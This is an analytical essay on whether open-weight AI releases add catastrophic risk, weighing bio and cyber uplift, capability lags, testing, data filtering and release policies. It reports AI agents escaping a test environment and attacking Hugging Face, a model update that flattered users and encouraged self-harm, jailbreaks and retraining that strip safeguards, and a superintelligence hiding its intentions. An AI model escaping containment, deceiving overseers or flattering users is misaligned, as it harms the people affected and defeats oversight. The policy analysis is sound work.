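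Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply to this sort of argument by separating skills that people learn quickly from those that take years. They estimate that someone working without supervision can learn basic manual techniques in weeks and a whole procedure in weeks to months. They put learning to adapt a procedure to unfamiliar conditions at months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented problem at years. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. They also note that about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, take part each year in a competition to engineer biological systems.

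The novice trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But very few people in either group completed all the core tasks, even with eight weeks and an equipped laboratory. Judging what has gone wrong is the skill most likely to limit a determined group, and better models could partly supply it. Models already do well on written troubleshooting questions, but users need some skill to describe a failed experiment accurately enough to get a useful answer.

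Removing the skill barrier would increase the danger by a smaller factor than it increases people's skill. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future version of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double. This is an opinion about a hypothetical result, and forecasters in the trial's companion survey had overestimated how many people in each group would succeed. Still, a smaller increase in attacks makes sense, because most people who acquire the skill won't want to use it in an attack, and those who do will still need materials and a means of delivery.

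### Software needs fewer steps

Software can be tested quickly, which speeds up research and also helps attackers use what they find. Attackers need almost no materials, can attack targets in any country over a network, and can copy an attack at no cost. A discovery may already be nearly a weapon, so a model that automates the research could also automate most of the work of using what it finds.

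AI agents have already carried out real intrusions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breakthrough Journal reports that human hackers had used many of the agents' methods for decades, and attributes the episode to poor containment, impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and the deliberate removal of safeguards. The episode is still relevant to misuse, because a malicious person with a copy of a model could deliberately create the same conditions.

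Ease of use does not by itself make software a black ball. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so Bostrom's economic threshold is a loss of more than $50 trillion a year for over a decade. An attack that cost $50 billion would be a historic disaster, but reaching the threshold would take about a thousand such attacks every year. Victims would disconnect systems and repair flaws long before then, and a single repair can protect millions of machines.

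In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander expects criminals to use open models for hacking and cause perhaps billions of dollars of damage, but he thinks governments would act well before the internet collapsed. This seems right for ordinary crime. An attack that destroyed the equipment behind food or power supplies might be an exception, but to kill 15 per cent of humanity, the damage would have to spread across much of the world and outlast the emergency response. Cyberattacks could therefore become common and very costly without making Bostrom's hypothesis true.

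Software still matters to the hypothesis as an example of what happens when few physical obstacles remain. A biological technology as easy to test and deliver as a computer program would be far more dangerous than biotechnology or software is now.

### How many people would do it

The objection that hardly anyone wants a catastrophe is correct, but it is compatible with Bostrom's figure of more than one person in a million for the apocalyptic residual, which leaves out almost everyone. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. He says most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack.

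No survey or crime statistic directly measures the share of people who want to destroy civilization. Those who do may not admit it in a survey, and counts of people who murder strangers may include many without that wish. A range from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand seems defensible, or 800 to 80,000 people worldwide. Bostrom's figure of one in a million is in the middle of that range, but any such figure is a guess about human motives.

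One rough check is to apply his figure to trained biologists. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Thirty years at that rate would produce about four million graduates, of whom about four would belong to the residual if graduates were typical of the population. None has killed close to 15 per cent of humanity. That could be because a degree is not enough, because graduates are less inclined to mass murder, or because the figure is too high. With only four such people expected, we cannot tell from the absence of a disaster which explanation is right.

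The share of people who would use a weapon also depends on what it does. Fewer people would want to use an agent that killed billions than a bomb that destroyed one city, since the agent would probably kill their own families and supporters. But a single successful attack with the agent would be enough to devastate civilization.

Groups can bring together motives and skills that rarely occur in the same person. Bostrom thinks Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda would probably have used the weapons they were seeking. Al-Qaeda had political aims, which might have made it reluctant to use a weapon that would also kill the people it claimed to represent. A group that wants destruction for its own sake doesn't have that reason to hold back, though it may find it harder to recruit.

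Alexander notes that in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. This is reassuring about the typical attacker, who is incompetent, but the median doesn't reflect the harm done by the worst one. If 99 attacks killed nobody and the hundredth killed a billion people, the median would still be zero.

He also argues that AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so the first successful ones should be small. He admits that progress might be too fast, and attacks too rare, for any attack to happen in between. Going from twice to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings. If each took four months, they would take three years in total. With one attempt every five years on average, there would be a 55 per cent chance of no attempt in that time. If AI also made attempts twice as frequent,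 as Alexander thinks it may, the chance would fall to 30 per cent. Those rates are invented, but they show that the small disaster he advises waiting for may not happen before much deadlier attacks become possible.

Rarity and incompetence are therefore weaker protections than they look, because both work by making a discovery hard to use. Dario Amodei, quoted in Transformer, worries that AI could make otherwise average malicious people capable, and let those who already have expertise do more damage. The rarity of a motive offers little protection once the people who have it no longer need rare skills.

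The two groups Bostrom names allow a crude estimate of how much ease of use matters. If a group with similar intentions appeared once every 15 years, and each had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding with a civilization-devastating weapon, the chance of at least one success in a decade would be about 0.7 per cent. If the weapon became easy enough for half of such groups to succeed, that chance would rise to about 28 per cent, with no increase in the number of people who want to use it.

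## Measuring what open release adds to the risk

By the earlier formula, 100,000 holders create a ten-year risk of about 1 per cent if one holder in a million is malicious and s is 1 per cent a year. That is the total risk from the holders of an open model. The decision to release a model should depend on its marginal risk, the difference in risk between a world where the developer publishes the weights and one where it doesn't. The second world still contains closed models, earlier open models and whatever rival developers publish next.

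Without the new release, the 100,000 holders would keep using the previous open model. If s were 0.6 per cent with that model, the ten-year risk would be about 0.6 per cent, so the release adds 0.4 percentage points. But if a rival was going to publish an equally good model six months later anyway, the release only brings the extra risk forward by half a year and adds about 0.02 points.

The rival can make the same calculation, so each company finds that its own release adds almost nothing, although the 0.4 points would disappear if both held back. A series of releases can hide risk in a similar way. If each of ten models raises the yearly risk by 10 per cent over the one before, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the ten models together multiply the risk by about 2.6. A company deciding alone has to take its rivals' plans as given, but an authority that could bind all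 of them should count the whole 0.4 points.

### Discoveries made with closed models

Some of the danger exists whether or not a model's weights are released, so it isn't part of the marginal risk. A researcher who means no harm may discover a black ball with a closed model and publish it, and keeping that model's weights private would not prevent this. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts also came from a closed model. A closed provider can block requests about known hazards, but its filters are unlikely to catch a danger that nobody has thought of.

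Users of closed models will often make such a discovery first because those models are ahead. Suppose a discovery becomes possible once models reach a certain level, and users of closed models would then take a year on average to make it. Open models reach the same level four months later. There is a 28 per cent chance that a user of a closed model makes the discovery during those four months. If the two groups are equally likely to make it first after that, users of closed models make it first 64 per cent of the time overall. Restricting open weights would not prevent any of those discoveries, and would only delay the rest until someone made them with a closed model.

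The marginal risk therefore comes mainly from people whom a closed provider would have stopped, either while searching for a weapon or while trying to build one from published work. Their number depends on how well the closed safeguards work. An equally capable open model multiplies the number of malicious users who can work unhindered by ten if those safeguards stop 90 per cent of them, and by two if they stop half. Closed safeguards do fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that FAR.AI, a security research group, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or general methods of getting past a model's refusals, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

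### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. It could stop distributing the file but not stop anyone from using or sharing existing copies.

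For most models this permanence matters less over time, because people move on to better ones, but it matters a great deal for a model already capable enough to help with a catastrophe. Tests on the day of release don't measure how the danger from such a model could change afterwards. It could grow as programmers write better software to direct the model and the hardware it needs gets cheaper, or shrink if people develop a defence.

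Nobody can monitor every use of an open model, and Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to study the risks or weigh drawbacks against benefits. An absence of reported misuse is therefore weak evidence that an open model is safe. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic runs Claude itself, which is partly why it was able to disclose that people had used the model in ways that could support biological weapons development. If the same people had used an open model on their own machines, the misuse might have gone unnoticed.

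Safeguards inside the model do not solve the problem. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports on a 2026 study with FAR.AI, which found that people could modify all 21 leading open-weight models tested to bypass their protections. Some models have few protections to begin with. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for good or harm. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

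CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. A malicious person might therefore get more help from an open model than from a closed one that is several months ahead but refuses to answer.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, may give longer-lasting protection. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological hazards, though another group found its version of the method ineffective on gpt-oss. The method seems to work better when developers exclude a whole scientific field rather than a narrow topic. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It may also protect less against a model that automates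 research, because such a model can read the missing papers later.

### How far open models lag

If open models are several months behind closed ones, defenders have that long to prepare for a new capability before everyone can download a model that has it. Estimates of the lag vary with the date and the kind of task.

| Measure | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
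| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks, models from January to September 2025 (UK AISI) | July 2026 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (UK AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* come from an index that combines many tests. The four-month figure is an average since January 2026. Over that period, the open models were 8 points behind on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

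UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the July tests in more detail. The institute, a British government body that evaluates AI models, gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The institute also had the models carry out attacks on simulated computer networks by themselves. One such attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

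Research projects are long too, so the seven-month figure may be a better guide to them, but UK AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it comes from a small number of simulated networks. The institute also cautions that its tests cover only hacking and don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In a preliminary assessment, UK AISI and CAISI found the newer Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent closed models at cyber tasks. No comparable figure exists for original research.

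These lags apply to models that need a rack of servers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best closed models within a year. If that also held for research ability, which nobody has shown, the number of people able to run a model with a dangerous capability could rise steeply several months after a large open model first had it.

Open models are also cheaper, which comparisons of ability don't measure. UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models always solved. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model. The extra attempts don't help if the open model can't solve the problem at all.

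### What a few months are worth

Suppose people discover a dangerous capability in a closed model and start work on a defence the same day. Open models get the capability L months later, and the defence takes D months. People can then misuse open models without a defence in place for D − L months, or not at all if the defence arrives first. The table assumes a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe during that period.

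| Lag | Defence takes six months | Defence takes five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months exposed, 0.5% | 60 months exposed, 4.9% |
| 4 months | 2 months exposed, 0.17% | 56 months exposed, 4.6% |
| 7 months | No exposure | 53 months exposed, 4.3% |

A four-month lag removes two thirds of the risk if the defence takes six months, but only about 7 per cent of it if the defence takes five years. If developers held back open models for another six months, the six-month defence would be ready before their release. With the five-year defence, exposure would fall only from 56 months to 50, and the risk from 4.6 per cent to 4.1.

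These figures assume, optimistically, that work on a defence starts as soon as the capability appears. Somebody first has to notice the capability, tell the people who can build a defence and persuade them to act. If that took three months, a defence that takes six months to build would be ready nine months after the capability appeared, and a four-month lag would leave five months of exposure instead of two. If a malicious person found a black ball and kept it secret, work on a defence might not start until the first attack.

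Software defences are usually quick to write, but users also have to install them. Developers of open-source software often publish the repaired code before users receive it as an update, and anyone can study the repair to find the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The defence time that matters here is the few days or weeks between the repair and the update, and shortening it may be the remedy.

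### What defenders gain

Defenders can download open models too, so any protection they gain must be subtracted from the marginal risk. The clearest example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff had to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the work in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model there also meant they didn't have to send stolen passwords or attack data outside the company.

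The attackers were closed models. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how an American company's models went out of control and a Chinese open model helped with the defence. Restricting open weights would not have changed the attack and would have made the investigation harder. In a blog post replying to Amodei, the programmer antirez uses the incident to argue that open weights are the mildest AI risk. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff are testing a new model or using it carelessly.

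He may be right about accidents, but that is little evidence about deliberate misuse. The benefit to Hugging Face, like the risk, should be compared with what would have happened without the model. Without GLM-5.2, its staff might have used an older open model, asked a provider to lift the filters for them, or spent several days going through the log. The company says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

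On 24 July, eight days after that disclosure, technology companies published a letter in support of open weights. CBS News counted more than 70 signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, gives more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model, whereas a closed one may fail in ways nobody outside the company can see. They also argue that if everyone depends on a few closed models, one failure or breach could affect everyone.

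According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they sell mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports an accusation that Anthropic talks down open models to protect its business from cheaper competition. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Hugging Face distributes the models. So the arguments have to be judged on their merits, regardless of who makes them.

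The letter's argument about defenders is strongest for software. When a defender finds and repairs a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it, and Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, also quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated. He says that a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The two claims apply to different victims. A large technology company can run an open model and rebuild its systems within days, while a hospital with old equipment and few engineers may gain very little from having the same model as its attackers.

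### Open misuse as an early warning

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests another way openness might reduce risk. He argues that people hate paying to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened yet, but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first one. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the Hugging Face incident. On this view, the criminal hacking he expects from open models would publicly test how dangerous those models are.

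A government that reacted to the first attack could stop the next release, but the attackers and anyone else who had downloaded the model would keep it. Alexander's plan works if the capability for mass destruction first appears in a later model, but fails if the weights that enabled a small attack could also enable a catastrophic one with better software or a more skilled user. Alexander is less worried about this than he was when OpenAI was founded. He assumed then that anyone with a leaked algorithm could become a leading laboratory. He now thinks that someone who downloads a model can use it but not improve on it.

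The public would also have to learn that an open model was responsible. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which model the attackers had used, or even whether the model was open or closed. OpenAI later recognized the work of its own agents. After an attack with an open model, there might be no company with records to check. Even if investigators traced a wave of hacking correctly, it would be poor evidence about biology, because hacking might become a thousand times easier while laboratory work stayed as hard as before. A government might also respond by restricting hacking tools but not biological ones.

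### Biology and fire

Amodei replied to the letter in a post on Anthropic's website, where he denies ever asking for a ban on open weights. He agrees that they widen access and give customers more control, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas a defence would take several years at best. He compares such a defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID vaccines.

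Amodei presents this as a worry and says that tests before release should settle whether it is justified. The novice trial gives some reason to doubt the first half of his claim, at least for mid-2025 models, because very few beginners finished the core tasks with or without AI. The second half is better supported, because supplying a vaccine takes much more than designing it.

Nielsen applies his example of fire to this problem, since a fire is also much easier to start than to defend against. Societies protect the surroundings, through building codes and other measures, rather than trying to make matches safe. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on such measures by 2014, nearly 2 per cent of its national output. Nielsen thinks people might protect buildings against pathogens in a similar way. He credits Carl Shulman with the observation that space in a high-containment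 laboratory costs only a small multiple of property in San Francisco. The comparison suggests that rich countries could afford much cleaner indoor air if biological disasters became common.

The comparison with matches supports open release only once protection exists. Anyone may buy matches today because most buildings won't burn down at once and a fire brigade will come if one catches fire. Restricting matches would be much more reasonable in a crowded city of wooden houses with no fire brigade. Fire also stays fairly local, so people could improve building codes after each of many separate fires. An engineered pandemic might not leave time to learn from the first case.

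Whether open release helps on balance depends on how much time it saves defenders compared with using closed models. If releasing a model brings the danger forward by four months, it reduces the period of exposure only if it also shortens work on the defence by more than four months. That is more than two thirds of the time needed for a six-month software repair, but only about 7 per cent of the time needed for a five-year biological defence. However, most of those five years would go on trials, manufacturing and refitting buildings, and closed models can already help with the design work. Open release would therefore probably save defenders less time than it saved attackers in biology.

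## Choosing between release, delay and restriction

The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't by itself recommend any rule for releasing models. Bostrom rejects a general halt to research but accepts narrow restrictions. For example, he thinks slightly cheaper nuclear energy could not make up for laser enrichment of uranium making it easier to build a bomb. He has little faith in withholding information and calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", because other people can rediscover a secret even if nobody leaks it.

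One of Bostrom's proposals is much like the choice between open and closed models. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. Researchers would still get their DNA, but the companies would see what they ordered. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access to a research model can likewise see what users request. However, a supplier can compare a DNA order with a list of known pathogens, whereas a request for help with open-ended research may look harmless until the result comes back.

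### Speeding up defences more than dangers

Bostrom recommends differential technological development as a general principle: slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order of invention still matters. Bostrom would hesitate to speed up the development of DNA synthesis machines, but he would promote disease monitoring, air filtration and ways of detecting secret weapons programmes.

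An open general research model fits this principle poorly, because its developer cannot choose which research it speeds up. Whether a release helps also depends on what we compare it with. In the earlier case, protective discoveries come four times as fast as dangerous ones, and the danger arrives first 20 per cent of the time. If an open model made protective research six times faster and dangerous research five times faster, that figure would fall to about 17 per cent, and the release would look like an improvement. But if a closed model with good filters made protective research five times faster and dangerous research only twice as fast, the figure would be about 9 per cent, so opening the model would nearly double the chance that the danger arrives first.

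These numbers are invented, and in software the comparison could be reversed. Closed providers' filters blocked Hugging Face's own investigators, so closed models may sometimes hinder defenders as much as attackers. An open model would satisfy the principle if it were good at protective work and bad at dangerous work. This is easier with a narrow tool, such as one that spots unusual patterns in hospital records, than with a model that can do research in any field.

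### Testing a model before releasing it

Amodei wants tests before release to determine whether a model is too dangerous to publish. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make worst-case testing a research priority, including tests of models deliberately retrained for harm. Testers would, for example, train a copy of the model to help with hacking and measure what it could then do. The original model's refusals are weak evidence of this because retraining can undo them, and Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make such retraining laborious. Well-meaning users can even weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model to a harmless purpose, according to a study cited in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

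Tests on a retrained copy of a model check whether open release would add materially to the danger. If the copy helps an attacker no more than the models people can already download, the developer can publish the model before anyone settles the larger argument about black balls. Most releases could therefore still go ahead after testing.

Testing can fail when outsiders make more attempts than the testers did. Suppose each serious attempt at retraining has a 1 per cent chance of bringing out a dangerous ability. A team that makes 50 attempts will miss the ability about 60 per cent of the time, and would need about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If 10,000 outsiders each tried once, at least one would almost certainly succeed and could share the altered copy. Testers also look mainly for dangers they know about, so they could pass a model that helps someone discover a new one.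 The failure would become obvious when an outsider got the model to do something its developer had said it couldn't, but by then nobody could withdraw the weights.

A developer can get some of this evidence earlier by releasing in stages. Casper and colleagues suggest starting with partial access, which lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Özcan and colleagues would make each degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. For riskier models with clear scientific value, developers could allow only vetted researchers to download them, much as UK Biobank limits its medical data to trusted users. They could also let researchers use the model in a controlled environment without downloading it.

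With vetted downloads, even a small chance of a leak from each recipient adds up to a large risk across many recipients. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of leaking the weights, through theft, carelessness or intent, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 5 per cent with 50 recipients and 63 per cent with 1,000. A leak is as permanent as a release, so a controlled environment is the better choice for researchers who don't need the weights themselves.

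Testing also achieves little if each company sets its own standard. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic judged its closed model Opus 4 to carry a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open R1 model, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no shared test that could have shown whether it was.

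### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Bengio and colleagues regard careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Filtering is a response to the claim that a dangerous technology will be easy to use, since a model that has never seen virology papers will be poor at teaching someone to grow a virus. It offers less protection against an undiscovered danger, because the papers describing it don't exist yet. Leaving out a whole field might still help by making the model worse at research in that field.

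One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model did, but it threw out many harmless documents. A developer may not learn that the filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Researchers don't know whether larger models need stricter filtering, or whether a model can assemble a dangerous skill from documents that are individually harmless. This last possibility is especially worrying for models that automate research, because they are built to combine scattered findings.

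A developer can test data filtering before release by retraining a copy of the model on some of the removed material. If the copy catches up with an unfiltered model after a day, the filtering gives little protection. If it doesn't, the filtering also makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers, since designing a vaccine takes much of the same virology as making a weapon.

Chinese developers are trying something similar for hacking. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson describe recent Chinese models as weaker at attack and better at defence. Such reductions would protect people from an open model only if retraining could not easily restore the missing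 abilities.

### Waiting for a fixed period

Open models already arrive several months after closed ones of similar ability, though no rule requires this. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the gap at about six months and expects it to last. His main concern is open models that escape human control, and he counts on the gap to give people time to prepare, with warning and help from closed models. A government could make the gap more dependable by forbidding developers to publish a model until, say, a year after closed models first matched it. The aim would be to have defences ready before anyone could misuse the open version.

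A fixed delay would spare officials from having to prove that a particular model was dangerous, and everyone would get the model eventually. No company or regulator would gain permanent control over who may use it. The main drawback is that users of open models would always be working with older systems.

No single delay suits every danger, since a year is ample for most software repairs but would probably be far too short for a biological defence. A government could instead allow release once the defence was in place, but in some fields that might amount to a permanent ban.

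Near the end of the waiting period, the government could see whether hospitals, for example, were still running vulnerable software and, if so, extend the period before anyone published the weights. Regulators would still have to decide when an open model had matched a closed one. Open models lag closed ones by different amounts in general ability and in hacking, so the choice of test could move the release date by several months.

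### Banning release above a threshold

A ban on publishing the most capable models would directly reduce the number of holders. A ban makes most sense if nobody knows how many holders it would take for one to find a black ball, because then only a very large reduction would help much. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too capable to release openly in any safe way. Withholding those models would leave most of the world without access to them.

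The threshold is hard to write. On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed a detailed one, though for export control rather than for preventing catastrophe. The proposal would require a licence to export the core technology of certain large models, including their weights. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the requirement would apply to a model if its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

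None of these criteria measures danger. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in three years with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold. A limit on parameters has a similar weakness, because distillation can put some of a large model's abilities into a small one. The ranking keeps up with progress, but a model drops out of the top ten once enough better ones appear, even though it is as dangerous as before. A ban based on ranking therefore only delays release, and for an unpredictable length of time.

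A threshold based on tests for dangerous abilities would fit the ban's purpose better, but it would have the same weaknesses as those tests. The ban would be failing if a model below the threshold turned out to help with weapons, or if a developer outside its reach published a model as capable as the banned ones.

Restrictions can also push users towards the models that remain available. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that in early June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening users was so complicated that Anthropic took both models offline, and interest in Chinese open models grew. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 per cent in January to 33 per cent in June. Most of that period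 preceded the order, and open models were already cheaper, so the order caused at most part of the fall.

An American ban might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even so. Courts are generally reluctant to let the government stop a publication in advance. *The Progressive* published its article on the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge by the Department of Energy.

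### Controlling materials instead of models

A government could leave models unrestricted and instead control what people need to use a discovery. Bostrom suggests tracking important biological materials and equipment, making suppliers check their customers, and screening staff in some laboratories. Bengio and colleagues include the worldwide screening of commercial DNA orders among their priorities. Such controls make a biological weapon harder to produce, whether the attacker uses an open model, a closed one or none. They also don't require AI developers in other countries to cooperate, though suppliers there would have to.

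Suppliers need to report suspicious orders as well as refuse them. Suppose 19 of 20 suppliers screen their orders and an attacker doesn't know which one fails to. If the others only refuse him, he can keep trying until he finds it. If they also report him, and each report has a 30 per cent chance of leading to his arrest, his chance of finding it before he is arrested is about 17 per cent. Inspectors can look for lax suppliers by placing test orders.

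Material controls do almost nothing about software, and they would not have helped in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where the ingredients were widely available. A new black ball might also need only things that nobody thought to control. Material controls therefore protect best against known biological dangers.

Among China's October proposals, Akin lists a ban on exporting gain-of-function techniques, which give disease-causing microbes new abilities. Bostrom accepts narrow measures of this kind. Such a rule covers a small, plainly hazardous area and leaves general research models unrestricted for other work.

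### Releasing without restriction

Supporters of unrestricted release argue either that openness adds little danger or that restrictions would not remove the danger without doing too much harm. According to *Победа открытых весов*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the signatories of the July 2026 letter warned that restrictions could weaken competition and push development out of the United States without guaranteeing safety. Alexander is neutral about open weights, but he thinks open-weight models are the only AI that users can truly own. He suggests that in an economy built on AI, such ownership could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

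If a model isn't checked before release, the first evidence of a mistake would be misuse. Some misuse has already occurred. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries. The hackers might have succeeded with other tools, and the harm from such attacks is far below Bostrom's threshold.

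Hardly anyone in the public dispute wants a complete ban. Even Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, opposed blanket bans in July, as did Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The disagreement is about models with dangerous abilities and how much evidence of danger a government should need before acting.

### Whether to wait for a small disaster

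Alexander would act in advance only where waiting for a first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of a superintelligence that wants to take over, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of criminals using open models. His reasons for waiting on open models are partly political. Supporters of open weights are strong and sure they are right, so he expects that a campaign against them now would use up all of AI safety advocates' goodwill and still fail.

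Bostrom argued in 2019 against waiting for a clear warning before acting, although he was writing about surveillance and global governance rather than AI models. In his example, a leading laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger posts a way for anyone to use the result for mass destruction. The warning might come only hours or days before the harm. He also doubts that a clear warning would be enough, since both superpowers recognized the danger of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament.

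Alexander's plan works if AI makes attacks deadlier slowly enough that a small attack can happen, and a government can respond, before developers publish a model capable of something much worse. In the earlier calculation, attacks take about nine doublings to go from twice to a thousand times as deadly. The table gives the chance that the first attack comes early enough, assuming a government then needs a year to stop further releases.

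| Time for deadliness to double | Time left for a first attack | Chance with one attack every 5 years | Chance with one every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | 10% | 18% |
| 4 months | 24 months | 33% | 55% |
| 8 months | 60 months | 63% | 86% |
| 12 months | 96 months | 80% | 96% |

The rates of attack are invented, and the table assumes that any attack would alarm a government and that investigators would trace it to an AI model. It still shows how much Alexander's plan depends on the speed of progress. Waiting would be a reasonable gamble if deadliness doubled every year, but a useful warning would be unlikely if it doubled every two months. Alexander expects hacking to alert people sooner, which would improve the odds if governments concluded that biological misuse was also becoming easier.

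Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on AI progressing quickly. Alexander is considering known weapons, such as anthrax, that AI might gradually make more effective. A new technology doesn't have to become deadlier gradually, because its destructiveness depends on physics or biology rather than on how fast models improve. AI could improve slowly for years and then help someone discover a weapon that kills millions the first time anyone uses it. Slow progress is therefore a good reason to wait when the danger is a known weapon, but a much weaker one when it is an undiscovered black ball. Bostrom would be right about known weapons too only if their deadliness doubled every month or two, or if a single release increased it very sharply.

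The events of 2026 don't settle the dispute. The US government restricted closed models in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so governments sometimes act without waiting for a disaster. In August, after the attack, the US government left open models out of a new safety review. But closed models had carried out the attack, so that decision is poor evidence of what a government would do after a disaster involving an open model.

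### When the leading open models come from another country

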